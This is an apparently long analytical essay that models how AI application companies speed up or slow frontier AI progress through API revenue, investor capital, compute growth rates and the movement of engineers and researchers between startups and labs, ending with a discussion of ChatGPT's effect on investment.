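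Investment in an application reduces OpenAI's funding only if OpenAI can't replace the investor. When investors want more shares than a lab is selling, as they did in Anthropic's share sale, someone else buys the shares and the lab loses nothing. Without the application, its investors might also have backed another small company instead of a lab worth a trillion dollars. So venture-funded API spending probably adds to the labs' money in most cases, but it adds less when a lab is struggling to raise capital.

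### Counting the same money twice

An estimate can easily double-count by adding an application's revenue to the money a lab borrows against that revenue. Suppose an application's net frontier revenue pays for $250,000 of research compute a year for five years, or $1.25 million in total. A lender offers the lab $1 million now, to be repaid with $1.2 million over the same five years. If the lab spends the loan on research compute and repays it from its research budget, it buys $1 million of research compute now and $50,000 later, for a total of $1.05 million. Adding the loan to the original revenue would give $2.25 million. The loan lets the lab do research sooner but reduces its total spending on research compute by the $200,000 of interest.

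Shares are different because a lab doesn't have to repay shareholders on a fixed schedule, so it can spend their money now and still spend its revenue later. But shareholders hope for eventual profits, and money paid out as dividends can't be spent on research. If v includes money from shareholders, s should be lower in later years to allow for dividends.

Investments by suppliers create a second kind of double counting. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and in the same deal Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If the investment pays for half of that capacity, Anthropic gets $30 billion of compute, not $45 billion. Amazon's investment in OpenAI also came with an agreement that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

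### A range for v

A reasonable range for v over several years is 0 to 0.8, with 0.1 as a middle value. The low end fits a lab like Anthropic in late 2026, which could already raise more than it could quickly spend. It also applies if investors don't respond to revenue that comes without better models.

The upper end assumes that each extra dollar of revenue adds $16 to the lab's valuation, as it seemed to between recent deals. Both labs raised about 14% of their valuation in 2026 across the two deals in the table. At that rate, the lab would raise about $2.24 more for each extra dollar of revenue. If it spent all of that and put 35% into research compute, the same share of total spending as Anthropic in the first half of the year, v would be about 0.8.

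For the middle value, the extra dollar of revenue adds $7 to the valuation, because $7 lies between the $2 to $3 for revenue that never grows and the $16 between deals. It also happens to be Dickens's figure. Raising 14% of $7 gives about $1 of capital. If a quarter of that becomes extra spending in time to matter, the capital multiplier is about 0.25, and 35% of it is roughly 0.1. The quarter is a guess that falls between Anthropic, which has hardly touched its investors' money, and OpenAI, which spends it quickly.

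With these values, the example company's $1.5 million of net frontier revenue attracts enough capital to buy about $150,000 of research compute a year, on top of the $375,000 that the revenue itself buys. Across the range for v, the amount bought with new capital runs from zero to $1.2 million. Together, s and v come to 35 cents of research compute per dollar of net frontier revenue, with a range of 5 cents to $1.30. The studies of drug development implied a similar range for this total, 8 cents to $1.44, but they are not a fully independent check because they also helped to set the low end of s.

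A builder that sends all its requests to one lab should adjust v for that lab's finances. In late 2026, v would be close to zero for Anthropic and well above 0.1 for OpenAI, unless the requests go through Microsoft and bring OpenAI no revenue.

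## How much time extra compute saves

At the middle values, the example company gives the labs about $525,000 of extra research compute a year, out of roughly $100 billion. Converting that fraction into time saved also requires the growth rate of the labs' research compute.

### From a fraction to days

Suppose the labs have C₀ of research compute today and it grows at the continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years they have C₀e^(*gt*). If an outside contribution makes it larger by a fraction *x* throughout, they have (1 + *x*)C₀e^(*gt*). This equals C₀e^(*g*(*t* + τ)), where

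τ = ln(1 + *x*)/*g* ≈ *x*/*g*

At every moment, the labs have the compute they would otherwise have had τ years later. The approximation is very good for small contributions. At *x* = 0.01, the error is half a per cent of the answer.

If compute grows fourfold a year, *g* is ln 4, or about 1.39, and 1% more compute saves 2.6 days. It saves 3.3 days if compute grows threefold and 2.3 days if it grows fivefold.

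If the labs' compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 0.38% a day, so they would have had the extra 1% within 2.6 days anyway. Because of this fast growth, an 11% increase saves the labs only about four weeks. The same percentage increase might have saved years in HIV vaccine research, where the budget was flat.

### Growth rates of compute

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* how fast compute spending has grown at the two largest independent labs: fourfold a year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023, and threefold a year at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's research compute grew faster than its total, increasing about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

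The world's computing capacity is growing more slowly. It grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 3.3-fold growth, and another that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time saved by 1% more |
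| --- | --- | --- |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6× to 3.3× | 3.1 to 3.8 days |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 3.3 days |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2.6 days |
| Compute used to train AI models | 4× to 5× | 2.3 to 2.6 days |
| Anthropic's research compute | 5× | 2.3 days |

Strictly, *g* should be the growth rate of computing capacity, not of spending. Cheaper chips make capacity grow faster than spending, while the higher rents of 2026 had the opposite effect on compute the labs rented at new prices.

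The labs' growth will probably slow once they have little compute left to take from other users, but there was little sign of a slowdown in late 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five big technology companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. Local opposition could slow growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

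### Temporary additions, lasting additions and faster growth

The *x*/*g* formula applies to a lasting addition that grows in proportion to the labs' own spending. If a company instead adds 1% to the labs' research compute for one year and then closes, the labs can't use the extra compute to train later models, but they keep what they learned from the extra experiments.

If the labs' knowledge depends on all the research compute they have ever used, and that total grows fourfold each year, the last year accounts for three-quarters of it. The company's contribution therefore makes the total 0.75% larger, which puts the labs two days ahead. A year later the total has quadrupled, so the same contribution is less than 0.2% of it and the lead is down to 12 hours. After another year the lead is about three hours.

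A change in the growth rate has a much larger effect. Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times today's research compute, which takes about five years at fourfold annual growth. Having 1% more compute throughout still saves 2.6 days, but raising the growth rate *g* by 1% saves 18 days, and more if the capability is further away. One application can't keep raising the labs' growth rate through its payments, because its share of their budgets would have to keep rising. A company that grows as fast as the labs adds only a constant percentage to their compute.

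*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast in a measure of capability. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

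OpenAI's o1 model had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). With one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years longer.

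Those dates are outdated. In the same paper, the models released in 2024 imply a doubling time of 143 days, and METR's later data also show faster growth than the original trend. With a 143-day doubling time, the two delays are 0.4 and 3.1 years. The second is still eight times the first because the ratio is the number of doublings left. That number falls as models approach the target, so a change in the growth rate matters less if it comes late.

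### What a compute slowdown would do

If the labs' compute growth slowed, an application's contribution would be worth more time. How much AI progress itself would slow is less obvious. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate this with a two-equation model. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the chain formula, it is:

H = F(M × T)

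dM/dt ∝ M^(1 − β) × E^λ

H is the time horizon, T is training compute, and E is the compute used for experiments. M is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods get more out of the same amount of compute. In the second equation, better methods depend on experiments, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Once growth reaches a steady rate, M grows λ/β times as fast as E.

Whitfill and colleagues then combine the model with the observation that time horizons and research compute have both grown at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, this is possible only if H is a power of M × T. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

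Whitfill and colleagues drew their data on OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. To convert dollars into computation, they guessed which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how efficiently they ran. They checked the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

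The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in 2025. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar keeps improving at its past pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. Compared with the simple trend, models complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later.

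More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

These dates are illustrative, since OpenAI made the projections before the surge in AI revenue in 2026. But if the labs' compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, 1% more compute would save 5.3 days instead of 2.6. The labs would also be spending less than the old trend implied, so a given sum would be a larger fraction of their total spending.

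### Progress that depends on people or data

The *x*/*g* formula treats compute as the only source of the labs' progress. Suppose instead that researchers' ideas also triple algorithmic efficiency every year, no matter how much compute the labs have. If compute grows fourfold a year, the labs' effective compute (M × T) then grows twelvefold. Adding 1% to their compute saves only 1.5 days, because better algorithms would have helped close the same gap.

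A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. At the tenfold rate, 1% more compute saves about one day.

Algorithmic progress probably needs both people and experiments. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that staff account for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and compute for one-third, and that the number of staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

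Adjusted with the same shares, the conversion gives a saving of about 2.3 days for 1% more compute if compute grows fourfold a year and staff grow 1.6-fold. The saving is about two days if staff grow two- to threefold a year, the range Cunningham and colleagues cite for frontier labs. A lab that also used the extra revenue to hire more people would recover some of the difference.

The correction could be larger if researchers are short of time rather than compute and compute can't easily substitute for them, because extra experiments may then add little. The full 2.6 days is closer to the truth if experiments are the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how easily labs can substitute compute for researchers was inconclusive.

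Some algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. According to one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency in the first stage of training improves 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small models. New methods that help mainly in large models would be less useful without growing compute, so extra compute would account for some of their benefit. This moves the estimate back towards 2.6 days.

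If compute is the main input to progress, diminishing returns don't change how much time an extra 1% of compute saves. They make the extra compute less useful, but they also slow the labs' ordinary progress by the same proportion, so the labs still need 2.6 days to make the progress that the extra 1% provides.

A shortage of good training data could also reduce the time saved, because more compute won't fully replace the missing data. But labs can use compute to filter or generate data, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design the training environments in which models learn new skills.

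### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems already help to build their successors, so extra compute today could speed up later research as well. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires the product of three quantities to exceed one:

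- **Return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate about 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability:** they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **Effect of capability on research:** how much research effort rises for each additional point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

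The first two estimates imply that each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual increase. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

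The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates and research depends on more than engineering. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

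Taken at face value, the 9% figure means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then another 0.35% or so, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original gain. This doesn't change the time saved by a lasting addition of 1% more compute, because the same effect multiplies the progress from the rest of the labs' compute equally. The labs would still have caught up in 2.6 days.

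However, feedback can greatly increase the effect of a temporary addition by making the capability arrive sooner. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the time a dollar saves depends on the labs' spending in the year the capability arrives. If spending quadrupled each year and AI researchers brought a capability forward from 2030 to 2028, spending in the arrival year would be one-sixteenth as large, so a dollar spent in 2026 would save sixteen times as much time.

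AI systems that do research also run on compute. As they take over work from human staff, extra compute can supply both the experiments and the workers, so the correction for staff should shrink. This also raises the time saved per dollar, but only from about two days per 1% towards 2.6 days.

Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. If the labs are two days ahead, they may receive the revenue from their next model and order their next chips two days sooner. In the extreme case, where all later compute depends on earlier capability, the two-day lead from a one-year addition would last instead of fading to 12 hours. But power stations and chip factories won't all finish two days early, so some of the lead probably fades. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback within AI research.

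Compute that arrives during a self-sustaining acceleration would save much less time. If experiments set the pace, 1% more compute shortens the process by about 1%, or seven hours in a month-long acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such a period would probably end when labs could no longer shorten the time it takes to build a better AI system and put it to work on the next one. The acceleration could also be limited to AI research and other work that is easy to check, in which case saving time on AI research wouldn't bring general capabilities forward by as much.

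### A range for g

A reasonable range for *g* is 0.7 to 2.5, with 1.4 as a middle value. The middle value corresponds to fourfold growth, which is between the growth rates of OpenAI's total compute spending and Anthropic's research compute. The low end corresponds to twofold growth, which assumes a slowdown in the next few years. The high end corresponds to twelvefold growth, which is the growth in effective compute if algorithms improve without any help from extra compute.

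With these values, a lasting 1% increase in research compute brings a capability forward by 2.6 days (range 1.5 to 5.3). For an application, a more useful unit is $1 million of extra research compute a year, growing in step with the labs' $100 billion. That saves about four minutes (range two to eight).

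## Where application startups take talent from and where it goes

An application company also affects the labs through the people it employs. An engineer building a literature-review assistant isn't improving a frontier model, which is why Forethought counts diverted talent as lengthening timelines. But the startup may have drawn her into AI from another kind of software, and a lab may later hire her. In that case the startup has sped up progress by training a future lab employee.

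### The accounting for one hire

Suppose a capability is *h* years away. Without the startup, the engineer would have gone to work on a lab's models with probability *q*. Instead she spends *t* years at the startup and then moves to a lab with probability *p*. If people who join a lab stay until the capability arrives, the startup changes her expected time on frontier models by *p*(*h* − *t*) − *qh* years.

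The labs don't gain or lose all of that time, because someone else would have filled the post. If the substitute would have done a fraction *f* of her work, the effect on the labs is:

change in lab-years = (1 − *f*)[*p*(*h* − *t*) − *qh*]

A lab-year is one year of an engineer's work on a lab's models. The factor (1 − *f*) applies to gains as well as losses, since a lab that hires a startup's engineer usually turns down another candidate who would have done nearly as well. Only jobs that improve models count towards *q* and *p*, so someone who joins OpenAI to build a billing page doesn't count, even though she may raise its revenue.

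The table uses invented probabilities, with *h* at four years and *t* at two:

| Person | *q* | *p* | *f* | Change in lab-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product engineer with no better prospects afterwards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.01 (4 days lost) |
| Product engineer whose startup attracts recruiters | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.9 | +0.01 (4 days gained) |
| Newcomer to AI | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.9 | +0.016 (6 days gained) |
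| Frontier researcher who may return | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −1.1 (13 months lost) |
| Frontier researcher who certainly returns | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.5 | −0.6 (7 months lost) |

The sign changes where *p* equals *qh*/(*h* − *t*), which is twice *q* in these examples. Spending two years at the startup therefore speeds up the labs only if it more than doubles the person's chance of working on frontier models. That could easily happen to someone who started with a 1% chance, but it is impossible for the researcher, who started at 80%. Even if she were certain to return, she would have to come back 1.6 times as productive to make up for the lost time. The supply effect matters more when the capability is further away: if the capability were ten years away, the startup would only need to multiply a person's chance by 1.25.

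### Where the staff would have worked instead

Labs recruit mostly from large technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, ranked the employers from which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire. Google and Meta lead the lists for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks appear on both. Two much smaller companies, Statsig on OpenAI's list and Windsurf on DeepMind's, had each made a deal with the lab that hired from them.

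These rankings are weak evidence of *p* for any one startup, because large employers rank high partly due to their size. A company of 40 people could lose a quarter of its staff to Anthropic and still not appear in the rankings.

Records of job changes give a broader picture of *q*. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies AI jobs by keywords in job titles and descriptions, then traces moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022, the top tenth of recruiting companies took 73% of the people who moved out of AI jobs, up from 56% in 2010, so an AI engineer who turns down a startup probably ends up at a large employer. But the ten US companies most central in this network of moves included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, which don't train frontier models,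 so *q* must be well below 73%.

The data also stop in 2022, and leadership in this market changes quickly. In an average year, about 27% of the most central American companies in the AI network dropped out of that group, compared with under 10% in the network for other jobs.

University researchers have increasingly moved to large companies too. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. After 2017, the share of young academics who left each year for big, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for other companies stayed at 2.6%. This comparison can't separate labs from application startups, because OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as long-established when the data ended in 2021.

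For a product engineer, a *q* of a few per cent seems reasonable. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by the British company Zeki Data that found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki may have missed some, but even twice that number would be a small fraction of the millions of professional software developers. For someone who already works at a lab, *q* is the chance that she would have stayed or moved to another lab, which is probably high.

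### How easily labs fill a post

Labs can clearly find people. According to Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in 2025, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026, so even the lab with the most publicised departures was still growing.

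The new people may not be as good as those who left. Zeki reports a net loss at DeepMind in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text), because 19.2% of the past year's leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 who left, so their number rose even if their share of the staff fell. These figures don't measure how the new specialists compare in ability with those who left.

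A lab may also fill a post by hiring from another lab. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If a startup hires a researcher from OpenAI and OpenAI replaces her with someone from DeepMind, DeepMind then has the vacancy. The chain ends only when a lab hires from outside the group, so *f* depends on how good that last hire is.

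The formula assumes that people who join a lab stay. According to the venture capital firm SignalFire, two-year retention is 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Many of the third who leave OpenAI apparently stay in frontier research; SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. If those who left OpenAI had quit frontier research altogether, the formula would need a large correction.

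The pay of the best AI researchers suggests that they are much harder to replace than product engineers, but it doesn't prove a low *f*. Akcigit and colleagues find that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001 after adjusting for inflation. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, a researcher who uses it 0.1% better than the next candidate is worth an extra $10 million a year. The lab would pay millions to hire her, even though it would make nearly the same progress without her.

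### What happens when scarce researchers move

The best evidence that an organisation can't quickly replace scarce experts comes from universities. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and studied how many of those universities' students later founded AI startups. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and 20% less early funding for their startups.

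Gofman and Jin found no such effect on other software startups founded by the affected universities' students, which suggests that a general decline at those universities doesn't explain the pattern. They also did not find that the universities attracted weaker doctoral students. They conclude that students most likely learned less about AI because the experts had left.

Untenured professors' departures had no significant effect, while those of deep-learning specialists and professors at top departments had a larger effect. This fits the distinction between frontier researchers and everyone else. But universities can't match industry salaries, so they probably find it harder than labs do to replace people. The harm also came through teaching, where it takes years to show, while a lab could notice within months if it lost the person who runs its training experiments.

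The study also raises a problem for the supply argument. If founders need advanced knowledge that they get from professors, startups use up expertise that universities produced, at least at the senior level. Startups may still teach their product engineers a lot about working with language models, but labs need that knowledge less.

Other studies show that moving changes what a researcher produces. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities, so that everyone in the comparison had been willing to move. Those who went to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because academics rarely patent anything, and the chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

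Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that moves to top technology firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year. A study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, summarised in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that researchers' published work also becomes less novel and less cited as they spend longer in industry. Companies may keep their most valuable ideas secret, though, so published papers probably understate what researchers achieve there.

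None of this measures whether the company that gained the researcher made faster progress. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop summary, listed that as a topic for research. The loss of public papers is also less relevant when someone leaves a lab for a startup, because labs publish less than universities. DeepMind, for example, introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, so other labs were already learning less from its staff.

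### Labs that buy application companies

Labs sometimes acquire a startup's staff in a single deal, but the number who then do research can be small. In one of the best-known talent deals of 2025, Google agreed in July to pay $2.4 billion for a licence to some of Windsurf's technology and hired several of its key people, without taking a stake in the company, according to Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (2025). Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* calls such a deal a "reverse-acquihire". The chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of senior staff joined DeepMind, while most of the 250 employees stayed at Windsurf, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*. If 25 people moved, *p* was 0.1 for the average employee.

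SpaceX instead took a whole company, completing its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, a month after the two released a joint model, Grok 4.5, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's AI division, xAI, badly needed people. All 11 of Musk's co-founders there had left, according to Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, and that Musk had filled gaps with people from Starlink and Tesla. Cursor's employees were working in xAI's offices weeks before the purchase agreement.

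This is the clearest case of an application company supplying staff for model development, but it is unusual. Cursor had already begun building its own models, so some of its engineers had relevant experience that engineers at a literature-review company wouldn't have. They also went to a lab that was behind its competitors, and helping it catch up doesn't necessarily make the next capability arrive sooner.

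The price doesn't show how much SpaceX valued the staff, either. Cursor's annualised revenue was $3 billion at the end of April, so SpaceX paid 20 times revenue, about the multiple at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026. Revenue growth alone could explain that price. Google bought no shares in Windsurf, so its payment is better evidence of what a lab will pay for a few people and their technology.

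OpenAI has made smaller purchases, including Statsig and the cloud platform Ona. The Decoder reports that OpenAI bought Ona to support its AI agents, which is closer to product work than to research on new models.

Workers who join a company through an acquisition often leave. Daniel Kim found that 33% of workers at acquired startups left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience (described in Somers, *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*). Ng and Stuart (2022) studied two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies and also found much higher turnover among acquired workers (*Acquired employees versus hired employees*). One possible reason is that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. AI labs may keep more of them by offering valuable shares that they forfeit if they leave early.

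Purchases therefore add little to *p* for an ordinary startup. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that a lab buys it, the lab moves half of the startup's engineers to model development, and a third of those leave within a year, purchases add 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.67, or less than 2 percentage points. Most of *p* has to come from labs hiring people individually.

### Startups founded by frontier researchers

Founders who leave labs take people with scarce skills with them, often including former colleagues. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had left earlier that year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

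A company that starts with that much money probably intends to train its own models, and its founders may advance general AI as much as they did before. The diversion argument applies fully only if the founders stop doing frontier research, for example to build a legal assistant on someone else's API.

Some researchers who leave labs soon return. Thinking Machines, a model developer founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By the following January it was losing researchers, and one of them, Lia Guy, was heading to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). A quick return can even turn the labs' loss into a gain. If a researcher with a *q* of 0.8 spends six months at a startup and then certainly joins a lab, the labs gain 0.15 lab-years, because they lose half a year of the researcher's work but a probable lab career becomes a certain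 one.

### Whether AI agents have made staff less scarce

With Claude writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2026, a lab that loses an engineer can probably replace much of her work with computing capacity. This pushes *f* towards 1 for product engineers and shrinks both the supply effect and the diversion effect.

Agents may have made the best researchers more important for now, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. If one researcher directs a dozen agents, the lab loses more when she leaves. That would change once agents could choose good experiments themselves.

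Hiring figures can't settle this yet. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, but these are averages over several years and could hide a recent slowdown. However, even DeepMind was still growing in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's count excludes managers and customer-facing staff, so labs evidently still wanted more technical people then, even with agents writing most of the code at one of them.

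### Likely sign and size

Cotton-Barratt's rule can convert lab-years into how much sooner a capability arrives. If 20,900 people's work were the only input to progress, one extra lab-year would bring a capability forward by 1/20,900 of a year, or 25 minutes. Attributing two-thirds of progress to staff and one-third to compute, as in one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, reduces this to 17 minutes. If staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year and the capability is four years away, the workforce will be 6.6 times as large by then, which reduces the estimate to about 2.6 minutes. This is probably still too high, because bigger training runs also improve models without any new ideas.

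For a typical startup with 20 product engineers, the illustrative cases range from a loss of 0.2 lab-years, which delays frontier AI by half a minute, to a gain of 0.32, which brings it forward by 50 seconds. Whether the effect is a delay or a speedup depends on how many of the engineers were new to AI and how many later join labs, and there are no published data on either for application companies. By comparison, an extra $1 million a year of research compute brings frontier AI forward by about four minutes, so the talent effect is small enough for most builders to leave out.

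A startup whose founders give up frontier research to build an application probably slows progress. Suppose four researchers leave, each as productive as ten average staff members. The last two rows of the table then imply a loss of 24 to 44 average lab-years, or a delay of one to two hours. To offset that at the middle values for money, the company would have to spend roughly $300 million to $500 million a year on APIs, growing in step with the labs' budgets. The factor of ten and the *f* of 0.5 are both guesses. If the labs could replace 95% of what these people did, the delay would be about 6 to 11 minutes.

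## How a successful product changes what rivals and investors do

OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $35 million (Fortune 2023). In January 2023, Microsoft was investing $10 billion in the company, nearly 300 times as much (Bass 2023). The upper end of the range for v assumes that each dollar of revenue attracts $2.24 of new capital. At that rate, $35 million of revenue would have attracted less than $80 million, so Microsoft was clearly investing for reasons other than OpenAI's 2022 sales.

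A product can attract money far beyond its own revenue by showing labs, competitors and investors that a market exists. The chain formula leaves out this demonstration effect.

Suppose it costs a lab $1 billion to enter a market that will earn it $5 billion if enough customers exist. If the lab sees a 10% chance of that, it expects to earn $500 million and stays out. If a startup's success raises the lab's estimate to 50%, the lab expects to earn $2.5 billion and enters, even if the startup's own sales are tiny. But if the lab's estimate had been 50% from the start, it would have entered without the startup's success. The effect of a successful product therefore depends on how much its success surprises labs and investors.

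### ChatGPT as the extreme case

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Carpenter (2022) reports in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that more than a million people used it within six days. *How ChatGPT breathed new life into the internet search wars*, in The Week, reports that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, Mathews and Kahn (2023) credit it with helping to create a "fervor among investors" for companies working on generative AI.

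Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) recalls that it declared a "Code Red" over the threat to its search business, and Fortune (2023) reported that it told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritise a response. Three years later, Sam Altman raised an alarm inside OpenAI about Google's Gemini 3.

An ordinary application is very unlikely to affect rivals and investors as much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT, so the product's popularity was evidence about those models as well as about the market, and it helped OpenAI raise money. A company that builds its product on another lab's model has to share the credit with that lab.

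Even ChatGPT affected investment less than the dates suggest. Microsoft was already in "advanced talks" to fund OpenAI on 21 October 2022, almost six weeks before the release, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Documents sent to investors had set a target of closing a deal by the end of 2022, according to Fortune (2023). ChatGPT can't have started these talks, though it may have increased the amount, which nobody had reported in October. OpenAI's valuation rose from nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale to about $29 billion in the January reports, but some of that rise may have come before ChatGPT.

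### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

The most detailed public attempt to estimate ChatGPT's effect on AI timelines is in the comments on Paul Christiano's forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. His post defended that work against the objection that it sped up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable.

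Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano objected that ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were already much better than most people realised, and that people would have found this out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and thought it would make more sense to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

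GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought their spending forward by three and a half months. To add $10 billion in total, ChatGPT would have had to attract about $34 billion a year of investment that would otherwise have started three and a half months later.

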